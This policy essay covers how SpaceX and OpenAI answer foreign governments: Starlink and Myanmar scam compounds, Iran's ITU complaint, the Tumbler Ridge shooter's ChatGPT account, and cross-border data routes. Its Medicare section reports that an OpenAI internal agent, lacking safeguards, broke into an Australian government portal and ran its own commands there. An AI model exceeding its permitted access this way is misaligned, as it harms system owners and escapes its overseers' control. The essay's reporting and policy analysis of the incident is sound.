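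Starlink provides satellite internet, not AI, but its operator, SpaceX, has had to decide for several years how to treat governments that have little power over the company. It has been asked to cut off criminals in Myanmar by Thailand and everyone in Iran by the Iranian government. When Thailand began asking in early 2025, Starlink had no licence in Thailand, Myanmar or Iran.

### How the scam compounds stayed online

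Around 30 scam compounds line Myanmar's border with Thailand, according to *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025). People there pose online as lovers or investment advisers and steal foreigners' savings. Some work willingly, but traffickers have lured others, whose bosses do not let them leave.

The compounds used to get much of their electricity and internet from Thailand. In February 2025 Thailand cut the cross-border internet supply to five areas with compounds, as Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* describes, and also cut off power and fuel. Some compounds already had Starlink dishes. Michelle Moore, who works for a charity on the Thai side of the border, saw the first ones at the compounds in 2023, after an earlier, brief Thai cut, according to The Nation Thailand's *Myanmar Scammers Adopt Starlink in Bid to Evade Internet Blackout* (2025).

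The International Justice Mission, an American anti-trafficking group, used mobile phone data to estimate Starlink use at eight large compounds. In April 2025 it counted 2,492 connections, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The comparison covers a whole year, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came after the February cut.

Starlink also grew in the rest of Myanmar. Before February 2025, it carried too little traffic to appear in the regional internet registry's statistics on the country's providers. Agence France-Presse reported that it ranked first every day from 3 July to 1 October. But millions of people who had nothing to do with fraud were using it, so the ranking is poor evidence about the compounds.

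### From requests to warrants

For most of 2025 SpaceX received only requests. In February a Thai politician, Rangsiman Rome, appealed publicly to its chief executive, Elon Musk. An American district attorney also asked the company to disconnect particular compounds. Neither had achieved anything by March, according to *Starlink* (Uren, 2025). In July a Thai police general said his country had asked foreign government agencies to persuade Starlink to block service in the border region. US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Musk the same month, and anti-trafficking campaigners continued their criticism.

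Thailand had some leverage over Starlink, which was waiting for a Thai licence. Uren pointed out that the government could use this leverage, since it had little reason to approve a service whose terminals might go straight across the border to the compounds.

In October an Agence France-Presse investigation found that the compounds were still expanding and had installed many Starlink receivers. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee began an inquiry. On 20 October Myanmar's military announced a raid on KK Park, one of the best-known compounds. The next day Lauren Dreyer, a Starlink vice-president, wrote that the company had "proactively identified and disabled over 2,500 Starlink Kits" near suspected scam centres (quoted in The Record, *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds*). She did not say when the company disabled them, so it is hard to know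 which of these events, if any, prompted it to act.

On November 12, the US Department of Justice said it was "seeking warrants" to seize satellite terminals at a compound in Myanmar. According to *DOJ Issued Seizure Warrant to Starlink Over Satellite Internet Systems*, a federal magistrate judge had signed one that Monday. American agents could hardly seize the terminals in person because a militia protected the compound. But the Stimson Center says the warrants also indicated that SpaceX should disable service to the terminals, which the company could do from the United States.

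The Treasury also imposed sanctions that day on the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, an armed group linked to the compounds, so SpaceX had to stop serving the group even without a request. It is difficult to know which terminals the group uses, because a subscription may be in the name of someone in another country.

| Who acted | What they did | Did it require SpaceX to disconnect anyone? |
|---|---|---|
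| Thai politician and US district attorney, early 2025 | Asked it to act against compounds | No |
| Thai police, by July 2025 | Asked foreign agencies to persuade it | No |
| Senator Hassan, July 2025 | Wrote to Musk | No |
| Joint Economic Committee, October 2025 | Opened an inquiry | No |
| US magistrate judge, November 2025 | Signed a seizure warrant | Apparently, for the terminals it covered |
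| US Treasury, November 2025 | Imposed sanctions on an armed group | Yes, for that group's terminals |

SpaceX disabled the 2,500 terminals before any known order required it to. It may have acted to avoid an order or because the publicity was embarrassing. It evidently had the technical means to disable them months earlier.

Kinetz reported for the Associated Press in December 2025 that at least two compounds still used Starlink after the disconnection. A worker in one of them said that three terminals had stopped working but a fourth had not. Starlink can disable a terminal by its identifier or deny service to a whole area. It probably disabled terminals from a list and missed one, since blocking the whole compound should have cut off the fourth terminal too. The Associated Press gave SpaceX the locations of both compounds and got no reply.

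At the second compound, Deko Park, a trapped man bruised from a beating was sending almost daily messages to a woman trying to help him escape. If he depends on the compound's Starlink connection, disconnecting it could also cut him off from her. That is a reason to combine disconnection with a rescue, but not a good reason to leave the compound online.

### Chatbots in the compounds

Some of the fraud involves American AI services. In September 2025 three people who had been forced labourers in Southeast Asian compounds told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT there to translate, play a role and write believable answers to victims' questions. The following month OpenAI said it had closed accounts of scam networks that appeared to operate from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to commit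 them. That estimate can include only the fraud that OpenAI recognises, and a scammer's request, such as translating a love letter, can look innocent.

SpaceX can locate a dish but can't read most of what people send through it, so it has to decide whether to disconnect a whole dish that dozens of people may share. OpenAI can't reliably locate its users, but it can read their conversations and close a fraudster's account without affecting a nurse who lives nearby. Losing a ChatGPT account does less damage to a scam compound than losing its internet connection, though, because the scammers can open another account or use a model they have downloaded.

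Anthropic's geofence, which leaves out Myanmar altogether, is worse than either measure at telling the two apart, because it excludes the nurse as well.

### What broad disconnection cost people in Myanmar

In 2026 SpaceX disconnected far more terminals. DVB's *Starlink disruptions hit Myanmar amid crackdown on cyber scam hubs* (2026) reported sudden outages in Kachin, Karenni and Arakan states and in the Mandalay and Sagaing regions. Service providers estimated that Starlink had deactivated more than 20% of the terminals in use in the country. Users said the outages mainly hit terminals that had entered through northern Shan State, a suspected supply route for the scam compounds. If SpaceX selected terminals by route rather than by use, it may also have cut off people with no part in the scams, such as a village clinic that bought from the same smuggler as a compound.

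SpaceX then announced that it would end its Global Roam plan for existing customers on 17 August. The plan let people use a terminal outside the country where they had registered it, and many in Myanmar relied on it because Starlink had no licence there. The company cited regulatory compliance but gave no more specific reason, according to Fulcrum's *The Humanitarian Costs of Starlink’s Policy*.

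Many Starlink users in Myanmar have no good alternative. Since the 2021 coup, the military has shut down mobile networks and internet service in areas where it is fighting, and the war has damaged telephone towers. Nearly 40% of townships have a partial or complete internet shutdown every month. An estimated 13 million people, almost a quarter of the population, rely on Starlink. Staff at thousands of clinics use it to refer emergency patients. Teachers and pupils from about 6,000 schools also rely on it, and most of these schools teach online because of the war. Aid groups use it to organise relief, and residents use it to warn one another of attacks.

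Fulcrum gives the example of Saw township, where the military stepped up its air strikes from April 2026. Without reliable information, villagers panicked and fled in several directions, some towards danger. Medical teams could reach the victims only once they had satellite internet.

By rough estimates, a 20% cut could have affected about 2.6 million people. One terminal can serve about 100 users, so 13 million users would need at least 130,000 terminals. A fifth of those would be 26,000, ten times the number SpaceX disabled in October 2025. Some people could share a neighbour's terminal, but it would be surprising if most of the disconnected terminals belonged to scam compounds.

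Ending a cheap plan is also a poor way to single out criminals. Global Roam cost about $120 a month, or little more than a dollar per person if 100 people shared a terminal. Starlink's Global Priority plan and older satellite services cost much more and limit data. A compound that makes millions from fraud can pay for them, but a clinic often can't. Local people expected the syndicates to have switched already. The syndicates had also begun working in smaller groups and moving inland, where some could use ordinary internet connections.

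More than 300 civil society groups asked the US government and SpaceX for a targeted way to restrict the compounds while keeping civilians online. The Stimson Center proposes that SpaceX regularly disable terminals at known locations, working with the police, the United Nations and groups that track the compounds. This should work fairly well for large compounds, which are easy to see in satellite images, but it will work less well for a dozen fraudsters in an ordinary house.

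### Iran's complaint to the telecommunication union

In January 2026, during mass protests, the Iranian government shut down internet and telephone services. Iran bans Starlink, but some people got around the shutdown with smuggled terminals. A student in Tehran with a terminal still faced OpenAI's and Anthropic's geofences, and it is unclear whether US sanctions allow the companies to serve her.

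Iran had been complaining about Starlink for years before this shutdown and took the matter to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Governments register frequencies with the ITU on behalf of companies. Norway did so for Starlink, and the United States later became responsible for part of the system. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board therefore addresses its decisions to Norway and the United States rather than to Starlink's operator, SpaceX.

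The basic rule is that a transmitter needs a licence from the government of the country where it operates. This favours Iran, because a Starlink terminal transmits as well as receives. Under a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's member states, Iran must do what it can to stop unauthorised terminals on its territory. If it does not succeed, the state that registered the satellites must cooperate "to the maximum extent possible".

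Norway and the United States replied that Starlink did not sell or activate terminals in Iran, that its terms prohibited their use there, and that it could not practicably check the location of every terminal. The Board found good reasons to doubt the last point. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*, which sets out the Board's decisions since March 2023, mentions a warning that users in Iran received in English and Persian. Starlink could hardly have sent it without knowing where they were. In November 2025 the Board added that Starlink had recently disabled more than 2,500 terminals "in a given area", so SpaceX's action against the compounds in Myanmar now supported Iran's case.

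In March 2026 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board concluded that Norway was breaking the rules. It urged Norway and the United States to have SpaceX immediately disable unauthorised terminals in Iran. Iran had also asked the Board to begin suspending Starlink's frequency registrations, but the Board decided that it had no authority to do so, according to ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026). One member said that the Board had used all its tools. It had already published its decisions on a dedicated web page, and it can now report the dispute to the World Radiocommunication Conference of 2027, where member states can change the rules.

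The United States argues that the Board has exceeded its mandate. It says the member states deliberately wrote the resolution narrowly and have not yet agreed on new requirements, since they will discuss them in 2027. The Board has a strong case that the terminals need Iran's permission. Its claim that SpaceX must locate and disable them is weaker, because the Board conceded that the resolution does not state this explicitly and called it "an implied requirement". Still, it is hard to see how Norway could be cooperating as far as possible if SpaceX has a tool that would solve the problem and doesn't use it.

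The Board noted in 2024 that SpaceX had disabled the terminals Iran had identified. Iran says it can't find the rest, because they are small and portable and the country is large and mountainous. According to news reports, Iran has jammed Starlink's signal. A senior ITU official told the Board that, strictly speaking, international law does not prohibit jamming within a country's own territory.

In October 2026, Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador, and an official complained that Norway had still taken no effective action (Xinhua, *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations*, 2026). The official said the Board's decisions obliged Norway to stop the transmissions, according to the Iranian state broadcaster (PressTV, *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion*, 2026). That claim overstates the Board's power,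 though the rules the Board was interpreting do bind Norway.

### Whether a neutral rule would help Thailand and refuse Iran

Many people would want SpaceX both to help Thailand against the compounds and to keep Iranians online. Any principle that justifies both has to work without naming the countries. Otherwise SpaceX would just be helping the governments that it or the United States prefers.

The union's rule gives authority to the country where the terminal is, so Iran can object to a terminal in Tehran, but Thailand has no say over one in Myanmar. Myanmar's military government could use the same rule against every clinic that relies on Starlink. States have good reasons to control transmitters on their territory, such as preventing interference, but the rule applies equally when a state wants to silence protesters.

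SpaceX could instead follow only the law of its home country. This would be predictable, and it fits what happened in November 2025, when the binding measures came from American authorities. But the compounds' fraud victims in other countries would then depend on the United States to act. After the order against Fable 5, many governments would also be reluctant to let Washington decide who can use a service they rely on.

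A provider could also disable any terminal that a government identifies, as SpaceX apparently did for Iran. This treats all governments alike and avoids mass disconnection. But police who find a dissident's terminal could report it just as easily as they could report a fraudster's.

Under the most promising rule, SpaceX would grant a request to disconnect a place if there were good evidence of a serious crime that almost every country punishes, such as forced labour or large-scale fraud, and if few uninvolved people would lose service. Human rights law similarly requires restrictions on communication to be lawful, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. That law binds governments rather than SpaceX, but the company could choose to apply the same test.

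Under this rule, SpaceX should disconnect Deko Park if Thailand asks. It should refuse Iran's request to disable every unauthorised terminal in the country, because most of the people who would lose service may have committed no crime except using Starlink. It should also refuse the Thai police's request to block service in the border region if ordinary residents there depend on it. If Iran produced good evidence of a scam compound on its territory, SpaceX should disconnect that compound. The rule therefore does not always favour Thailand over Iran, which is an advantage of the rule.

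Someone would still have to judge the evidence. In January 2026 Iran told the Board that unauthorised terminals had contributed to "terrorist operations", and it has since accused the United States and Israel of using Starlink for espionage. Some of these accusations could be true, especially during a war. SpaceX is a poor judge of them because it sells services to the US military and wants more of that business. Uren mentions a $537 million contract to supply Ukraine's armed forces. Iran's government is also a poor judge of whether its own shutdown was necessary.

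An independent body could review requests and hear appeals, but the people it was meant to protect might be afraid to use it. A clinic in Myanmar that wanted its terminal back would have to prove it was a clinic, and probably say where it was and who ran it. The know-your-customer checks that the Stimson Center recommends for satellite companies would collect much the same information. If the military obtained this information, the clinic could become a target.

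## OpenAI, Canada and Australia: when an AI company must answer or warn a foreign government

Unlike SpaceX, an AI company often has evidence of a danger in its own records, because users reveal it in their chats. OpenAI had flagged the account of a young woman in Canada months before she killed eight people. It also learned from its records that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website in Australia.

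A foreign government may want a company like OpenAI to hand over a user's data on request, to warn it about a dangerous user, and to report harm caused by the company's own systems. The law treats these duties separately. For example, police may be able to force OpenAI to hand over a conversation even if no law requires the company to tell them the conversation exists.

### The account behind the Tumbler Ridge shooting

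On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia (B.C.). She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained how the company had handled her ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had flagged the account, and staff considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account in June 2025 but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a police referral.

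About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, and some saw signs of real violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In a lawsuit against the company, British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's federal police, and that OpenAI's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this allegation.

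The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. But once OpenAI closes an account, it can no longer see what the user writes there or tell whether the danger is growing. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed. The company found it only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

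Mother Jones, an American magazine, has since reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made and later advised her on improving it. The Canadian Press notes that the magazine relied on several unnamed sources. If the report is accurate, OpenAI has to answer for ChatGPT's responses as well as for its failure to call the police.

### Why OpenAI did not have to call the police

Canada's federal privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but does not require it to. Canadian law does require internet companies to report child sexual abuse material, but it has no general equivalent for threats of violence. OpenAI therefore set its own threshold for calling the police.

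B.C. and the victims argue that OpenAI was negligent anyway. The best-known American precedent is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A therapist knows the patient personally and has professional standards for judging danger. OpenAI doesn't know its hundreds of millions of users personally and has no such standards for judging them. But its staff did examine this account, so it is unlike a phone company that never listens to calls. The patient in *Tarasoff* had talked about killing a woman whom the therapist could identify, so the plaintiffs' case will probably be harder if Van Rootselaar named no target.

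The plaintiffs also have to show that a warning would have helped. B.C. says in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The claim is plausible because Canadian police can ask a judge to let them remove guns from a dangerous person's home. Whether the police would have had enough evidence depends on what she wrote.

### What OpenAI and the Canadian government changed

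*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) reports that Solomon summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting and was disappointed that it brought no "substantial new safety protocols". In the letter O'Leary sent two days after the meeting, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

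O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for calling the police "several months ago". A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company can treat violence as a real risk. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria.

Global News repeatedly asked OpenAI when it made this change and got no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI changed its criteria before 10 February, it had a rule under which it would have called the police about Van Rootselaar, but had not applied it to accounts it had already closed. Solomon later said that OpenAI would review its old cases and report some to the RCMP. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

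In March, the health ethicist Bélisle-Pipon (2026) argued in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* that OpenAI was offering voluntary changes to head off government oversight. The federal government did introduce Bill C-34 on 10 June. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, AI chatbot services would have to identify risks of harm and act on some of them, overseen by a new Digital Safety Commission. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies could face administrative penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and higher criminal fines for the most serious offences.

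The bill would not have forced OpenAI to call the police in June 2025. According to *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times opinion piece against the bill, section 51 would make chatbot services refer people who express an intention to harm themselves or others to a suitable crisis service. Section 58 would make companies tell the commission what criteria, if any, they use to alert the RCMP. The commission could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. A company could therefore keep a high threshold for alerting the police as long as it disclosed that threshold, though the commission could criticise it before anyone got hurt.

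B.C.'s attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). In September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone would be accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)).

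### British Columbia's attempts to get the conversations

OpenAI shared the accounts with the police but refused to give the conversations to the B.C. government. When Sharma announced the province's lawsuit on 21 September, she said people "should all be asking them why".

B.C.'s Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC), which is independent of the government, was running its own investigation. It first requested information, then issued a *production order*, which is a binding demand for specified material. The OIPC announced on 27 October that OpenAI was challenging the order, according to its *Newsroom*. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company took the matter to the B.C. Supreme Court.

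OpenAI had meanwhile asked the federal court in California to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that they belonged in B.C., partly because courts there could compel evidence more easily. This is consistent with its challenge to the production order, because many of the witnesses and records it had in mind are Canadian, while the order concerns OpenAI's own documents. But if OpenAI won both arguments, the victims would have to sue in B.C. and the regulator there would still lack the documents.

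The conversations came out first through the lawsuits. They were already in the California court's files, but OpenAI wanted them kept secret. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited B.C.'s privacy law and the RCMP's investigation, but neither the province nor the RCMP had asked for secrecy, and B.C. opposed it. The judge also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting disclosure of people's electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT.

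### Four routes to a user's data

The last finding could affect foreign police everywhere. The act generally stops a company it covers from giving the contents of communications to a foreign government, even if the company wants to help and the government has a valid order under its own law. Foreign police have four main ways to deal with this restriction.

The fastest route is *voluntary emergency disclosure*, in which a company may hand over content without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Congress wrote this exception for American authorities, so a cautious company may send the material to the FBI and let it contact the foreign police. This can take a few hours, but the company decides whether the danger is serious enough to justify disclosure.

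The second route depends on the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that allows the United States to make agreements letting other countries send certain orders to American companies without going through the US government. Britain has had such an agreement since October 2022 and Australia since January 2024. Both agreements cover serious crimes and bar the partner country from targeting Americans or people in the United States. They only remove the American legal obstacle, so the company's duty to comply comes from British or Australian law. British law normally allows seven days to comply. Canada opened negotiations in 2022, but no agreement appears to have taken effect, so the RCMP could not use this route after Tumbler Ridge.

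The EU created the third route with its e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026. A judge in one member state can send a production order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another. An order for a user's conversations is usually allowed only if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. The company must answer within ten days, or within eight hours if there is an imminent threat to life, physical safety or critical infrastructure. If it disobeys, member states must be able to fine it up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. The legal representative is separate from the representatives that DeepSeek needs under the GDPR and the AI Act.

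The regulation probably covers ChatGPT. It applies to services that let users communicate with one another, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. Someone who talks only to ChatGPT is not communicating with another user, but ChatGPT keeps a history of conversations and files, and since late 2025 it has also offered group chats. OpenAI could argue that people come for the answers and that storage is only a convenience. A chatbot that keeps no history and has no group chats is probably not covered.

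Mutual legal assistance is the slowest route. The foreign government asks the US Justice Department for help, and American prosecutors get a warrant from an American judge. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that this took about ten months on average.

| Route | Who decides | Usual time | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary emergency disclosure | The company | Hours | Refuse |
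| Order under a CLOUD Act agreement | An authority in the partner country | About a week for a British order | Object, first to that country and then to the US government |
| EU production order | Usually a judge in a member state | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Object on limited grounds |
| Mutual legal assistance | Both governments and a US judge | Months | Challenge the warrant in a US court |

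If the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover ChatGPT, OpenAI would be freer to answer foreign police directly and would find it harder to cite US law as a reason to refuse. Its users would also lose some protection, because the act limits what American authorities can get from a company. Both conclusions are tentative, because Corley was deciding whether to keep court documents secret and found only that OpenAI had not made its case. Another judge could decide differently after hearing fuller arguments.

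### One police request by two routes

Suppose police in Lyon arrest a local man on 7 December 2026 for burning down a shop, and they want to read his ChatGPT conversations. France has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, and there is no emergency because the fire is out.

Under the e-Evidence Regulation, a French judge signs a production order, and OpenAI's European office receives it on Tuesday 8 December. OpenAI must preserve the conversations from that day and send them by Friday 18 December. If the police had needed them to find a second bomb and the order had arrived at 9 am, OpenAI would have had to send them by 5 pm. The French authorities don't have to notify the country where the office is, because the crime took place in France and the suspect lives there.

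OpenAI could object that American law forbids it to comply, but it would have to do so within the same ten days. A French court would then decide whether to uphold the order. OpenAI would not have to hand anything over until the court decided, so a conflict of laws could extend the ten-day procedure to several months. The French judge might cite Corley's ruling as a reason to doubt the objection.

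With mutual legal assistance, the police first have to write a request that meets the American standard of probable cause and have it translated. In an invented timeline that adds up to the ten-month average, the French justice ministry sends the request on 11 January 2027. In March, an American lawyer asks for more evidence that the man used ChatGPT to plan the fire. The French reply in April, a US judge signs a warrant in July, and OpenAI produces the conversations in August. American officials check them and send them to France in early October.

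The delay can also destroy evidence. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. If the man had deleted his chats the day before his arrest, they would be gone by 5 January, before the request had left France. The police would have to ask at the start for the data to be preserved.

### How many requests AI companies receive

Governments seem to have been slow to use any of these routes for chatbots. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data and disclosed information about 132 accounts, according to its transparency report. By comparison, Britain sent American companies about 20,000 orders in the first two years of its CLOUD Act agreement, almost all to intercept communications in real time.

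Where the law requires OpenAI to report, it reports far more to the authorities than they ask for. American companies must tell a national clearing house when they find child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI sent it 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025. These reports cover both files that users uploaded and attempts to generate such material.

These figures are old for a market that has grown so quickly, and they predate the shooting. Counts of government requests also leave out cases that a company refers to the police on its own initiative. O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". Regularly publishing the number of referrals, and the share that led police to a real danger, would show whether the looser criteria work.

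### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the danger came from OpenAI's own software. Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The fullest account comes from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them by date.

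OpenAI had asked an internal agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review of "billions" of agent runs |
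| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials find out |

The agent found a way to run its own instructions on the server without a password. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, or kept its access. This was OpenAI's own finding, but Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also called the direct consequences minor.

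OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to report it. The first delay is easier to excuse because the company apparently discovered the breach only by searching old records, though it arguably should have noticed an agent breaking into a government server much sooner. It is harder to understand why OpenAI took four weeks to send a short email, or why it used an inbox meant for the public. The Australian government then added another nine days of delay.

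### Which laws required OpenAI to report the breach

None of Australia's main reporting laws seems to have applied to OpenAI. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours, and organisations that hold personal information must report a breach likely to cause serious harm. Both duties fall on the organisation that suffers the breach, on the assumption that whoever caused it will stay quiet. But only OpenAI knew about this breach until September.

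Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report certain safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and risks of catastrophe, so an intrusion into a statistics website probably doesn't qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's emergency services office, which has no obvious duty to tell Australia.

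Criminal law also offered little help, because offences of unauthorised access generally require a person who knew or intended what was happening, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in. Several Australian experts wanted the company prosecuted. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

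### Australia's proposed rules

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The new laws are due to start in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI*, 2026).

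The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as decided, but the recommendation is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted by Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows such incidents, in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The reporting would cover misbehaving models as well as cyberattacks. The government has not set a deadline.

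A limit of 72 hours from discovery, which is common in data protection law, would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. It would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. A company could even delay its deadline by not looking for incidents, so a reporting rule needs a duty to monitor agents as well. It also needs an office that checks for incoming reports at night.

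Another recommendation is a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. This would close the gap about intention, but it could discourage reporting. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records, and Australia might otherwise never have heard of it. A company that faced prosecution would have a reason to search less thoroughly or describe its findings vaguely. The law could reduce this problem by treating a prompt and complete report as evidence in the company's favour, and by punishing concealment more severely than the breach.

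Australia would find it as hard as Italy and Britain to enforce a penalty against a company abroad, but it has more to bargain with because foreign AI companies want to use data centres in Australia. The Straits Times reports that the breach has increased scrutiny of data centre approvals.

### How far the duties should go

The case for a duty to report incidents is the strongest, because it would burden users very little. OpenAI could have described the breach without revealing anything about a customer, and Services Australia could have fixed the vulnerability in August instead of September. The main risk is that regulators would miss serious reports among thousands of trivial ones. Limiting the duty to incidents involving systems outside the company would avoid most of this problem.

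A broad duty to warn the police about users is much harder to justify, because attackers are so rare. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and an automated system detects 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people. If human reviewers dismiss 95% of these and keep 80 of the real cases, the police would receive about 580 referrals. About six in seven would be false, and real systems may well do worse.

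People wrongly referred would include novelists, players of violent games and people who were briefly angry. Armed police would go to some of their homes. Others might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, even when it would have persuaded them to get help. But police can handle a doubtful referral with a phone call or a visit, and when the threat is mass murder, 580 referrals could be well worth checking to find 80 real cases. The strongest argument for a duty is that OpenAI's executives should not alone decide how much risk people in Tumbler Ridge have to accept.

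The duty would also require surveillance, because a company has to scan everyone's conversations to find dangerous users, as OpenAI already does. If a law required the scanning, courts might treat the company as acting for the state, and constitutional limits on police searches could then apply. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an official statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake. Geist, a law professor, would rather have companies disclose more about what they do than report more to the police. Section 58 of the bill comes fairly close to that approach.

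Publishing OpenAI's threshold for telling the police would not have helped in June 2025 if nobody had objected to it. A narrow duty could go a little further by requiring a company to tell the police when its own reviewers conclude that a user seriously threatens to kill or badly injure someone, even if the user has not named a date. Banning the user would not be enough, but the company would not have to report everyone its software flags.

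OpenAI also serves people in countries where the police arrest critics of the government, and those governments could copy the Canadian or Australian rules. A law that required warnings about "threats to public order" could force OpenAI to report a student who asks ChatGPT how to organise a march. Foreign requests for data are subject to some safeguards against this. The United States makes CLOUD Act agreements only with governments whose laws it considers adequate, and it can refuse mutual legal assistance for political offences. A duty to warn has no such safeguards, because the company sends the information before any judge or foreign ministry has seen it.

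Limiting the duty to threats of death or serious injury would help, but a repressive government could still describe a protest as a plan for violence. The company would have to read the conversation itself and refuse if it found only dissent. It could refuse more easily from California than from an office in that country, where the police could arrest its staff. This is an argument against requiring every AI company to open a local office, even though such offices help democratic governments enforce their laws.

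A company that wants to warn the police also has to know which country's police to contact. If a user connects through a VPN, the company may contact the wrong one. If the user buys access from a relay, the company may find only the relay's account and be unable to name the user.
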